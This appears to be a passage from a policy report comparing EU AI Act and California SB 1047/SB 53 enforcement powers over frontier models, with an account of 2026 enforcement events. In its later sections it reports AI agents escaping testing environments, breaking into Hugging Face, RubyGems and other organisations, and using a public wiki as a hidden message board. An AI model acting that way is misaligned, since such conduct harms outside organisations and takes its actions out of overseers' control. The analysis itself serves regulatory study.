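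Experts appointed under Article 92 do not have this conflict, because they work for the Commission, though they might still hope for a job with the developer later. The evaluators that developers choose under the Code of Practice have much the same conflict as SB 1047's auditors, so the details of the AI Office's scoring system matter.

### The case for each model

Direct testing gives the EU evidence that does not come from the developer. If a company claims that its model cannot help someone build a weapon, the AI Office can test that claim on a copy with the safeguards removed, without showing the company the questions. Even rare tests could make developers more honest, since the Office might discover a bad result that a company left out of its model report. An audit based on the developer's records would not reveal a danger that the developer never tested for.

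The weakness is that using the power is optional. No model has to undergo an official evaluation, and a unit of about 40 people that also has to read reports and answer alerts may seldom have time to conduct one. A government worried about competitiveness could also leave the power unused without changing the law.

SB 1047 would have required every developer to pay for an audit every year, whether or not an official asked for one. The number of audits would therefore have grown with the industry without the state adding staff. Auditors would also have examined things that a model test cannot show, such as whether managers overruled the safety team or whether the company could shut a model down. The public would have seen at least part of each report.

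SB 1047 was weakest once an auditor had found a problem, because California's Attorney General would have had no technical staff to investigate it. The Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill from June 2026, handles this better. As the committee describes it, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license the auditors, review their findings and refer cases to the US Attorney General. The centre would also evaluate AI systems itself, so if an auditor reported that a developer had skipped its virology tests, the centre could run them.

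## Stopping a release and imposing penalties

If the European Commission believes a model is dangerous, it can itself demand that the provider not release it, and a provider that disagrees has to go to court afterwards. Under SB 1047, California's Attorney General would have had to convince a judge before stopping a release.

### From dialogue to recall

If informal compliance dialogues do not resolve its concerns, the AI Office may use its formal powers, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Office can also hold a more formal "structured dialogue" before the Commission requests a measure. This dialogue is optional under the European Commission's text of the article, so a provider cannot insist on one.

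If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers during the dialogue to reduce that risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which a company can end an investigation by promising to change its behaviour, without a finding that it broke the law. The danger is that the Commission closes a case on a vague promise. Under its implementing regulation of July 2026, the Commission can reopen proceedings for a fine if the provider has broken a binding commitment or given misleading information, or if the model's risks have changed significantly.

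Article 93 allows three kinds of measure. All of them must be "necessary and appropriate", and only one has a further condition.

| What the Commission can request | Further condition |
|---|---|
| Compliance with Articles 53 and 54 (documentation, copyright policy, training summary, EU representative) | None |
| Steps to reduce a systemic risk | An evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" |
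| Restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model | None |

Oddly, Article 93 requires the Commission to evaluate a model before requesting a better filter against questions about viruses, but not before requesting the model's withdrawal. EU law partly corrects this by requiring measures to be proportionate. The Commission would have to explain why a milder measure would not be enough, though it could reply that Article 93 allowed nothing milder without an evaluation.

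The first row also leaves out Article 55, which contains the duties for the most capable models. If a developer protects its model's weights badly, the Commission cannot use the power in that row to request better security. It would have to evaluate the model, restrict it or start proceedings for a fine.

*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined forty AI laws, standards and company policies and found binding stop requirements in only seven. Article 93 was the only one of the seven that applied to general-purpose models, and it covers only their availability on the market. It gives no official the power to switch off a running model, and it would be hard to use against a model that its developer runs only internally. Under a separate power, the Office can withdraw or recall a finished AI system, such as a developer's own chatbot, after notifying the national authority (ai-act-law.eu, *Art.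 75 AI Act*).

Signatories of the Code of Practice have also promised to hold back, restrict or withdraw a model whose systemic risks are not acceptable. But as Perez points out, each signatory decides for itself whether its model's risks are acceptable.

Article 93 uses the word "request", and the penalty for ignoring a request is a fine. A provider that ignored one could keep selling the model until the Commission had completed the proceedings for that fine.

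### Interim measures

The July regulation, which took effect on 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026), contains a power meant for emergencies. Under its Article 5(3), the Commission can order interim measures against a provider, including keeping a model off the market, if three conditions hold:

- The matter is urgent because of a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects.
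- The provider appears to have infringed the Act. This is a "prima facie" finding, meaning one that rests on a first look at the evidence.
- The Commission has not yet opened proceedings for a fine.

The last condition is hard to explain. In his comments on the draft, Uuk called it arbitrary because investigations of complex models take a long time and a serious risk may appear halfway through. He also asked the Commission to state that interim measures apply to models already in use. The final text keeps the condition and does not include that statement. If the Commission opens a case too early, it may lose the power to impose interim measures just when it starts to learn more.

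Article 5(3) also sets no maximum duration for an order and does not specify what a provider must prove to have it lifted. Perez contrasts AI law with aviation on this point. In March 2019, American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second crash, before anyone had established the cause. They let the aircraft fly again only after specifying the repairs each one needed. A developer under an interim order would have no list of required fixes unless the Commission wrote one.

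### Whether a developer can infringe the Act before release

An interim order requires an apparent infringement, and a developer with an unreleased model could again argue that the Act does not yet apply to it.

But before release, providers must already notify the Commission of a model that will reach the compute threshold and, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. The Future of Life Institute, in its overview of the Act's enforcement provisions, considers it highly plausible that the Commission can also fine providers for breaching these procedural duties. A developer that trains a very large model without notifying the Commission could therefore infringe the Act months before release.

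A developer that files everything on time would be harder to stop. Suppose the company in the biologist's example, whose unreleased model gives usable instructions for making a virus, has notified the Commission and appointed a representative. The Commission would need to find another breach. The strongest option is the Article 55 duty to mitigate systemic risks, including those that stem from a model's development. The company seems to be neglecting that duty already, because it plans to release a model whose safeguards fail in an afternoon. It would answer that it still has six weeks to fix the safeguards, and that the duty does not bind it until release.

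Nobody has tested these arguments in court. Under the current text, interim measures are easier to use against a developer with bad paperwork than against one whose model is dangerous but whose paperwork is in order.

The objection about scope would no longer apply once the model was released, so the Commission could wait and issue its order that same day. The public might then have a few hours of access to a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but the order would come too late for a model that anyone can download, because people would already have copies.

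### Whether the Act authorises interim measures

Article 5(3) of the Commission's implementing regulation may be invalid. It provides for interim measures against general-purpose models, but the AI Act never mentions such measures, and under EU law an implementing regulation can fill in the details of an act but cannot add to it.

CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association of technology companies, made this argument against the draft, saying that the AI Act and the EU's general regulation on market surveillance allow such measures only against AI systems, not models. It asked the Commission to delete the paragraph, adding that an order against a model could disrupt many products built on it and might be technically unworkable for open-source models. Verfassungsblog (2025), an academic law blog, had published a similar objection to the third draft of the Code of Practice, arguing that the Commission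 would overstep its implementing powers if it approved that draft unchanged.

The regulation's wording supports the critics. It cites two articles of the AI Act as its legal basis. One lets the Commission set out arrangements for evaluating models, and the other lets it set out arrangements and safeguards for proceedings that may end in a fine. An order that keeps a model off the market is not an evaluation, and the Commission can issue one only before opening such proceedings. The preamble does not mention interim measures.

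By contrast, Uuk argues that Article 5(3) merely clarifies that the Commission may act quickly against serious risks. He relies on the precautionary principle, which lets EU authorities act against a serious danger before the science is certain, and stresses how fast one model's failures can spread to the products built on it.

A stronger argument comes from *Camera Care* (1980), in which the Court of Justice held that the Commission could order interim measures even though the competition regulation then in force did not mention them. The Court reasoned that the Commission's final decisions might otherwise come too late to have any effect. The same reasoning fits a power to withdraw models. However, EU legislators later wrote interim measures into the 2003 competition regulation, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, so they knew how to grant this power when they left it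 out of the AI Act.

The critics have the better argument on the text, but *Camera Care* gives the Commission a real chance of winning. The Commission could reduce the risk by requesting a restriction under Article 93 at the same time. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* shows that providers have the procedural rights in Article 18 of the market surveillance regulation, which normally give them at least ten working days to comment before a measure takes effect. In an urgent case, the authority can act first, hear the provider as soon as possible and promptly review its decision.

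That would answer another of CCIA Europe's complaints, that Article 5(3) gives providers no right to be heard. It would also close a gap in the penalties. The AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider for ignoring a measure requested under Article 93 but does not mention interim orders, so a provider could argue that disobeying an order based on Article 5(3) alone was not itself punishable.

### What a Californian court would have had to find

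Under the California Legislature's final text of SB 1047, the Attorney General would have had to show that a model was a covered model and posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm in order to enforce the ban on using or releasing it.

The bill did not define "unreasonable". Judges know the word from negligence law, where they weigh the likelihood and severity of an accident against the burden of preventing it, usually after the accident has happened. In the biologist's case, the judge would have had to estimate how likely someone was to use the model to make a virus and cause mass casualties. The developer could have argued that an ordinary person could find the same instructions elsewhere. If so, the harm would not have counted under the bill.

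Several other duties required the developer to take "reasonable care", for instance in choosing safeguards. The bill listed four considerations for judging this:

- the quality of the developer's safety and security protocol
- how faithfully the developer had followed it
- whether the protocol was worse than, similar to or better than those of developers with comparably powerful models
- how rigorously the developer had investigated, documented and managed the risks of critical harm

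None of these was conclusive. That matters most for the comparison with other developers, since a weak protocol compares well when every rival's is weak too. A court could still have found the whole industry careless. The prohibition on release did not mention reasonable care, so a judge could also have blocked a release by a developer that had taken every sensible precaution, if the remaining risk was unreasonable.

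The Attorney General would often have had an easier case to bring. The bill allowed injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something, for any violation, whether or not it had caused harm. The Attorney General would not have needed a virologist to show that a company had not published a protocol or could not shut its model down. Both duties would have applied before training began, so a developer could clearly have violated SB 1047 long before release. But a judge might only have ordered the company to write the missing protocol and then let it release the model.

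SB 1047 let the Attorney General sue "for a violation", but a company that plans to release a dangerous model has not yet violated the bill's prohibition. California's Unfair Competition Law would probably have filled this gap, because it lets the Attorney General seek an order against anyone who "proposes to engage" in an unlawful business practice, and SB 1047 left other laws in force.

### Temporary orders in California courts

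Because a full trial can take years, the Attorney General would have asked for a temporary order. SB 1047 set out no special procedure for such orders, so California's ordinary rules would have applied.

The fastest court order for stopping a release is a temporary restraining order. The applicant normally has to tell the other side by 10 a.m. on the court day before the hearing. A judge can grant the order without notice if great or irreparable harm would occur before the other side could be heard, but must then hold a full hearing within 15 days, or 22 if there is good cause.

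At that hearing the judge decides whether to issue a preliminary injunction, which lasts until the trial ends. The judge considers how likely the applicant is to win at trial and how much harm each side would suffer in the meantime. Government applicants have an advantage under laws that expressly allow injunctions, as SB 1047 would have done. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), the California Supreme Court held that if the government shows a reasonable probability of winning under such a law, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that the order would do it grave or irreparable harm, and the judge then compares the actual harms. A developer that could not release its main product for a year could probably have shown such harm.

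The timing of an order would also have mattered on appeal. In California, an order that forbids something normally stays in force during an appeal, while an appeal automatically suspends an order that requires the defendant to change the existing situation. An order not to release a model is clearly of the first kind. An order to withdraw a model that millions of people already use might be of the second kind, in which case the developer could have kept the model running until the appeal ended.

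Perez doubts that courts are suited to this work. They mostly act after an incident, depend on someone to bring a case, and are least able to deal with a catastrophe that unfolds faster than they can respond. In the biologist's example, six weeks would have been enough to obtain an order. Finding evidence that would persuade a judge would have been harder, because the Attorney General had no technical staff and the test results were in the developer's files.

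American judges expect evidence about the particular danger at issue. After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster, the federal government ordered a six-month halt to deepwater drilling. A judge blocked the moratorium because officials had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that exploded. The government replaced it with another to the same effect. Similarly, a warning that frontier models in general are dangerous would not have been enough to stop one company's release.

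An executive order can be much faster. In June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the US government used export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from that model and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez, citing Axios, writes that the company had 90 minutes to do so. The government disclosed no specific national security finding. A California judge would have had to give the company a hearing, which would have made a mistaken or political order less likely.

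After winning an injunction, an enforcer also has to check that the company complies. A court once ordered Apple to let app developers link to outside payment pages. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the purchases, and the court held it in contempt. A layperson can easily spot that kind of evasion. But if a judge had ordered an AI developer to improve its safeguards against weapons misuse, someone would have had to test whether the new safeguards worked.

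### What a breach would cost

In the EU, the Commission does not have to show that anyone came to harm before it fines a provider. The maximum under Article 101, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, applies to four kinds of intentional or negligent conduct:

- infringing the relevant provisions of the Act
- ignoring a request for information or giving a false or incomplete answer
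- failing to carry out a measure requested under Article 93
- refusing access to a model for an evaluation

Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for providers that withhold information or access. The European Commission's current text of Article 101 has no such tier, so a provider that refuses to hand over its model for testing risks as large a fine as one that breaks a safety duty. Christoph's figures match Article 99, which covers companies that give false information to national authorities.

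SB 1047 capped its main penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and at 30% for each later violation. That cost was based on average cloud prices at the time of training. The penalty was available only for violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety.

A hypothetical company has a worldwide turnover of $10 billion and spent $200 million on computing power to train a covered model. For simplicity, this example treats one euro as equal to one dollar.

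| Law | Calculation | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | 3% of $10 billion | $300 million |
| SB 1047, first violation | 10% of $200 million | $20 million |
| SB 1047, later violation | 30% of $200 million | $60 million |

The European maximum is 15 times California's maximum for a first violation. If the company had released the model without a safety plan and nothing had gone wrong, California could not have imposed a penalty of this kind. The gap is wider for a very large company. Christoph puts 3% of the turnover of Alphabet, Google's parent, at more than €9 billion.

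California's maximum penalty, however, would have been higher for a young company with an expensive model and few customers. If its turnover is $300 million, 3% of that is only $9 million, so the EU's €15 million maximum applies, which is less than California's $20 million.

SB 1047 would also have let the Attorney General recover damages, punitive damages and legal costs. After a disaster, these could have been far larger than the penalty, which in the example is 4% of the $500 million in damage that counted as a critical harm. They would have come too late to prevent the disaster, but the prospect of paying them might have made a developer more careful.

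Even the maximum European fine may not make a rich company comply quickly. Three percent of annual turnover is about 11 days of sales, and a provider might earn more than that by keeping a model on the market during the proceedings. Other EU laws address this with periodic penalty payments, which accumulate until the company complies. Uuk noticed that both the AI Act and the draft regulation mention such payments without specifying when the Commission can impose them or how large they can be, and the final regulation doesn't specify this either.

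### Safeguards that slow a fine

The Commission must send a provider preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond before imposing a fine. The draft had set a minimum of 14 days, and CCIA Europe had asked for four weeks, or up to two months in complex cases. The response may be no longer than 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence.

Once the provider has the preliminary findings, it can ask to see the Commission's file. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other companies' secrets removed. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see unredacted documents but must not show them to their client. They have a week to ask for a version that they can share. If the company that supplied a document objects, the Commission must settle the dispute in a further decision. The provider can ask for more time to reply while access is being settled, so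 the reply may take longer than 21 days.

The Business Software Alliance (BSA, 2026) objected that providers can respond only in writing. In competition cases, companies can ask for an oral hearing before an independent hearing officer, and the trade group thinks disputes about model design and systemic risk need one just as much. The Commission did not add oral hearings.

A fined provider can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission normally has five years from the end of an infringement to impose a fine. Each step in its investigation restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, and time spent in court does not count.

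These rules should produce sounder decisions, but they also make fines poorly suited to emergencies. Cases under the Digital Services Act suggest how long a fine might take. According to Christoph, none of the Commission's early cases led to a fine within the first year. The Commission opened its case against the social network X in December 2023 and imposed its first fine on the company two years later.

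This delays the punishment for refusing a request to withdraw a model, but not the request itself, which the Commission can make before it opens proceedings for a fine.

### Developers abroad and models anyone can download

Most of the largest AI developers are American or Chinese. A foreign provider must appoint a representative in the EU, whom the AI Office can contact, but Article 101 allows fines only against the provider.

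Inside the EU, the Commission depends on national authorities to carry out coercive measures on their territory, according to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a study of how the AI Act applies to AI agents. Member states also collect the Commission's fines. Outside the EU, the Commission has little legal help. California's statute on foreign money judgments, for example, excludes fines and penalties, so the Commission could not use it to collect a fine from a company in San Francisco.

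This hardly matters for companies such as Google and OpenAI, because they have European offices and customers they do not want to lose. A developer that publishes its model for free download and sells nothing in Europe has much less to fear.

SB 1047, by contrast, would have been easiest to enforce against developers based in California. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the state, where a judge could have held them in contempt for disobeying an order. If a developer had set up separate companies to avoid liability, the court could have made the whole group pay. The bill's duties would also have covered developers outside California, but an order against a laboratory in Beijing would have been very hard to enforce.

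Neither design provides a way to retrieve copies of a model that people have already downloaded. BSA notes that an open model may run in thousands of places across the EU after the original provider has stopped hosting it. A recall under Article 93 binds only the provider. SB 1047's shutdown duty would likewise have covered only copies the developer controlled.

The Californian bill did include one tool that didn't depend on the developer. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to be able to promptly shut down any of their machines that a customer was using to train or run models. This could have stopped a foreign developer that rented its computing power in the United States. But the bill did not specify who could order a shutdown, so if the cluster company did not cooperate, the Attorney General would again have needed a judge's order.

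## What the enforcers did in 2026

Between 2 August and early December 2026, the European Commission is known to have used one of its compulsory powers over general-purpose models, the request for information. It has said publicly that it could recall a model, but has announced no orders or fines. In California, SB 53 has been in force since January, and the public sees little of how state officials use it.

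### Access to Mythos before August

In the first half of 2026, the AI Office could ask to examine a model but could not require access. This became a political problem with Anthropic's Mythos, which campaigners later named as the leading example of a new model with dangerous cyberattack capabilities. After revelations about Mythos, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules for those models.

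By the time Virkkunen answered, Anthropic had offered the cybersecurity agency ENISA access to the model. She pointed out that developers would have to comply with requests for information and, where necessary, give access to their models starting in August, as Pisonero Hernández reported. Until then, Anthropic could choose which agency saw the model and on what terms. ENISA does not decide whether a developer complies with the AI Act.

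If the US government repeated its June order barring foreign nationals from Mythos 5, the Commission could still require Anthropic to provide access, but Anthropic might have to break American law to comply.

In July, OpenAI admitted that one of its agents had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then admitted that one of its models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during tests. On 31 July, two days before the AI Office's powers took effect, senior Commission officials said developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems* (2026).

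### The August requests

Accounts differ on the date of the first formal requests. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, gives 24 August, while others give 29 August. The earlier date fits the evidence much better, because Euractiv reported on Wednesday 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reported the same day that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests.

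The later date could belong to a second set of letters. Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), which carries a Reuters interview, describes questions about safety in late August and further questions about transparency and copyright later. But Euractiv had already described both subjects on 26 August, so the copyright questions did not begin with a second set, if there was one.

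The safety questions probably went to fewer companies than the headline figure suggests. Euractiv's figure of more than 30 is for the copyright requests, which went to developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions. Only some developers of the most advanced models received safety questions. Mätzler likewise says providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their Article 55 duties.

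Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or an AI from stealing a model. It also asked how much access outside evaluators receive, what developers do with outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. According to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), she added another security question in October, asking whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

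It is harder to establish whether OpenAI and Anthropic were among the first recipients. In August the Commission did not name any company, and Virkkunen said some providers had received no request because the Office had been in close dialogue with them for months. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report that the letters went mainly to companies outside this informal exchange. In September the Commission said it was in close contact with both OpenAI and Anthropic.

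Virkkunen first named the two companies on 9 October, according to the dpa-AFX news report *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) adds that several Chinese companies had also received binding requests. Its account could mean that all of them were on the August list. Virkkunen also told the scientific panel that the first requests had gone to providers of the most advanced models around the world, which sounds like OpenAI and Anthropic.

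The two companies probably received their requests later. Euronews reported on 14 October that the Office had written to them after finding the documents they had volunteered insufficient, which is consistent with the Office having at first kept them in informal dialogue. If the requests did come later, the two developers with the best-known incidents received formal questions after developers that had only failed to answer an email about copyright.

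### Incident reports, tests and talk of a recall

On 5 September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. Two days later the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report about it, according to Cornelißen. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the report had arrived.

The date matters because OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed it, and the longest reporting deadline in the Code of Practice is 15 days. If the incident was serious enough to fall under the Code and OpenAI reported it only in September, the report was probably late. Regnier said such reports are more than a formality and must describe precisely what the company intends to do.

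By 10 September, ENISA was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The Commission has not announced a decision ordering either company to provide access, so the access was probably voluntary. ENISA's work therefore shows that EU officials can test the most capable models when developers agree, but not how well the AI Office would handle a developer that refused.

On 11 September, researchers revealed that in May OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. When a journalist asked Regnier about OpenAI's agents that same day, he said it was high time for providers to "get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to publicly raise the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents.

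The Commission attached no deadline or demand to its warning. It also declined to say which versions of the companies' models were available in the EU, so outsiders could not tell which model it might have recalled.

### Questions about escaped agents

Virkkunen confirmed in a speech in Dublin on 14 October that the Office had started enforcing the rules. She did not name the companies there, but Euronews reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the Hugging Face break-in and the intrusions into three other organisations.

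The Commission sent the two companies more questions that autumn. In November, according to Uuk's summary of a report in Rapporteur, a Commission spokesperson said the new questions covered how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. On 25 November, it confirmed that it had asked about "all instances in which models breached containment".

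That last question is the most useful because it also covers incidents the Office has not heard of. Members of the scientific panel had warned Virkkunen in October that many incidents may go unreported, according to Bot Mutiny's account of the Euronews report. The RubyGems attack, which took about four months to become public, suggests their concern was justified.

### Whether the AI Act covers an escape from testing

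Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act's exemption for research and testing before release clearly covers the summer's incidents. In his view, lawmakers never anticipated agents that escape during tests, and it would be hard to argue that a developer had put such an agent into service.

An anonymous Commission official agreed with part of this. The official said "We won't enforce in the testing phase," but argued that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. Euronews reported that the Commission compares the situation to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the break-in affected customers in the EU.

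Scannell has the better reading of the exemption. The exemption depends on whether a developer has placed the model on the market, and the Act has no provision ending it when a test causes damage in the EU. The Commission could point out that the same provision excludes testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines that as testing an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, and nobody intended the OpenAI agent to hack Hugging Face.

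The Commission has a stronger argument if an escaped agent ran on a model that was already on the EU market. The provider would then have Article 55 duties for that model, including the duty to mitigate systemic risks, even if the agent was part of an experiment. The companies know best whether this was the case in any of the incidents. OpenAI's incident reports do not settle the question, since a careful company may report an incident without accepting that it had to.

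The comparison with a virus also reveals a weakness in the Commission's position. Laboratory safety rules are meant to keep a virus from getting out, but on the official's reading, the AI Office would not intervene during testing and could enforce the Act only after an escape. Virkkunen, however, told Reuters on 9 October that the Act covers a model's entire life cycle. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and no court has ruled on either.

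### What the Commission had opened, ordered or fined

By early December 2026, the Commission had sent formal requests to more than 30 developers and had questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about specific incidents. Euronews called this an investigation, but the Commission had not announced formal proceedings for a fine against any developer. It also had not announced an official evaluation under Article 92, a measure under Article 93 or a finding that anyone had broken the Act.

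Virkkunen said on 9 October that she was assessing the replies to the August requests. Euractiv reported that a company that ignores a request can expect a second one, and risks a fine if it ignores that too. The Commission therefore seems to treat its "simple" requests as a first step. The maximum fine of 7% of turnover mentioned in the Reuters interview is not the limit for providers of general-purpose models.

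By October the Commission had also designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under another law, the Digital Services Act. In a paper that Uuk summarises, Lena-Maria Böswald of interface explains that this law covers risks from ChatGPT's design and use, such as those to minors and elections, but does not regulate how a developer builds or trains a model.

### California's first year with SB 53

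Developers in California report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, normally within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform a suitable authority within 24 hours. Large developers also send the agency regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

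The Attorney General enforces the law, but these reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, which may share them with other state agencies. Employees can take concerns about catastrophic risks directly to the Attorney General. Only the Attorney General can sue a large developer for a civil penalty, of up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish a safety framework, failing to report an incident and not following the developer's own framework.

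In the best-known complaint, made in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by breaking its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cyber capabilities as high, and the group argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and said it was confident that it had complied. The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

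After the Hugging Face break-in, others took legal action first. A legal nonprofit sued OpenAI in San Francisco under California's computer crime law, according to Bot Mutiny, and OpenAI called the suit completely without merit. The nonprofit could not have sued for penalties under SB 53. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, confirmed in September that it was investigating AI companies. On 14 October, it reportedly demanded documents on safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

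Bot Mutiny's coverage of these cases mentions no suit by the Attorney General under SB 53. This is weak evidence that there was none, and it is not evidence about inquiries, which can stay confidential. SB 53 also exempts incident reports from the state's public records law. Until 2027, the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General do not have to publish anonymised summaries of the reports they receive.

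It is also unclear how many people the Attorney General has assigned to SB 53. The Department of Justice may have hired fewer than the eight it once estimated, or none, because another agency now receives the incident reports.

### What SB 53 can show about SB 1047

SB 53 is the closest thing to a test of SB 1047, because the same Attorney General enforces it against many of the same companies. But the duties it imposes on them are much lighter.

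| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No |
| Who receives incident reports | Attorney General | Office of Emergency Services |
| Normal deadline for a report | 72 hours | 15 days |
| Loss of control that injures nobody | Reportable if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm | Reportable mainly if the model deceived its developer and this showed a materially higher catastrophic risk |
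| Maximum penalty for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the training compute | $1 million |

OpenAI may not have had to report the summer's Hugging Face break-in as a loss of control under SB 53, because nobody is known to have been injured. Under SB 1047, it might have had to tell the Attorney General within 72 hours, because the agent had acted in a way that no user requested. OpenAI could still have argued that the break-in did not increase the risk of mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

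SB 1047's safety duties would have begun before training, leaving less room in California for the dispute lawyers in Brussels are now having.

Like SB 53, SB 1047 would have required developers to follow their own written plans, and its supporters expected the public to catch developers that did not. The Midas Project's complaint suggests they were right. It also shows that such a case can depend on the meaning of a few words in a document the developer wrote. Under SB 1047, a private auditor would have had to decide every year what those words meant, whereas SB 53 leaves the question to the Attorney General.

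A lack of cases under SB 53 would be weak evidence of how the Attorney General would have used SB 1047. The office might have been more active under SB 1047, with a ban to enforce, audit reports to read and the power to seek an injunction for any violation. It might also have been just as inactive, since neither bill gave it a technical adviser. SB 53 also provides no way to find out whether a court would have stopped a release under SB 1047.

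### Whether Brussels acts only after harm

In November 2026, Pour Demain, The Future Society and CeSIA addressed an open letter to the EU's national leaders in the European Council. They were joined by two members of the European Parliament, Reinier van Lanschot and Lukas Sieper, and by researchers including Stuart Russell. According to Uuk's summary, they describe a seismic shift in systemic risk over the year and say that developers lost control of AI systems, which then attacked European IT systems. They ask the Commission to follow up its information requests by using the rest of its powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

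Much of what happened in 2026 supports the critics. Officials called for better monitoring after the July break-ins, raised the possibility of a recall after a series of further revelations, and spent the autumn asking about damage that had already occurred. OpenAI had acknowledged the Hugging Face hack before the Office's powers took effect, but the first public confirmation that the company had received a formal request came on 9 October, almost ten weeks after those powers began.

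The Commission replies that the law is strong enough. Virkkunen told Reuters that lawmakers had prepared for new developments by requiring risk assessments, outside experts and continued monitoring. According to Digital Journal's *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026), the EU considers the Act powerful because of the threat of massive fines or even bans. Virkkunen also said that the EU is ready to take all necessary steps to make companies comply, Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports.

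The Commission's defenders can add that four months is too short to judge an enforcer. The RubyGems attack and the break-in at Hugging Face happened before the Office could compel anyone to act. The August requests also covered precautions, such as protection against theft and access for outside evaluators, which a regulator interested only in past incidents would have had less reason to include.

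This explains why there was no fine by December, since the Commission's early cases under the Digital Services Act took far longer than four months. It explains less well why there has been no official evaluation. By mid-October the Office had already judged the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, and it can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk without first asking for more documents.

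The Office may have had sensible reasons to wait. ENISA was already testing two of the most capable models, and an evaluation ordered while the Act's reach was in doubt could have led to a court challenge. But if OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers to the autumn questions also prove insufficient, the Office will have met the Act's condition for a compliance evaluation as well. Its short record will then no longer explain sending another letter instead of ordering one.

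## Whether either could act before deployment

To stop a dangerous model before release, an enforcer first has to establish that it is dangerous and then obtain an order that binds the developer. Three intervals determine whether there is time for both:

- **Notice** runs from the day the enforcer has something to examine, such as a working version of the model or a specific warning, until the planned release.
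- **Assessment** is the time the enforcer needs to reach a finding it can defend.
- **Order** is the time from that finding to a decision the developer must obey.

The enforcer can act before deployment only if the notice period is longer than the time it needs to complete the assessment and get an order. If it has four weeks' notice and spends three weeks testing, for example, it has one week left to get the order.

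### How much notice enforcers can expect

The EU's notification may arrive months before a release, but it doesn't give the AI Office a finished model to test. The notice becomes useful once the developer has a version close to the one it will sell. For OpenAI's GPT-5, that was about four weeks before release, when METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, received access.

The safeguards may be ready even later. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute could not properly test the final configuration of the model's safeguards, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said its own outside testers had confirmed that the configuration blocked every serious cyber bypass they had verified, but the institute had no independent result to compare with that claim.

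Neither law guarantees four weeks before release. The Code of Practice's model report isn't due until the day of release, and SB 1047's compliance statement would have been due after it.

The United States has a longer window, but developers' participation is voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 encourages developers to give the government early access to new models and expressly rules out mandatory licensing, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer shares it with trusted partners, which usually happens before public release (law firm Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*).

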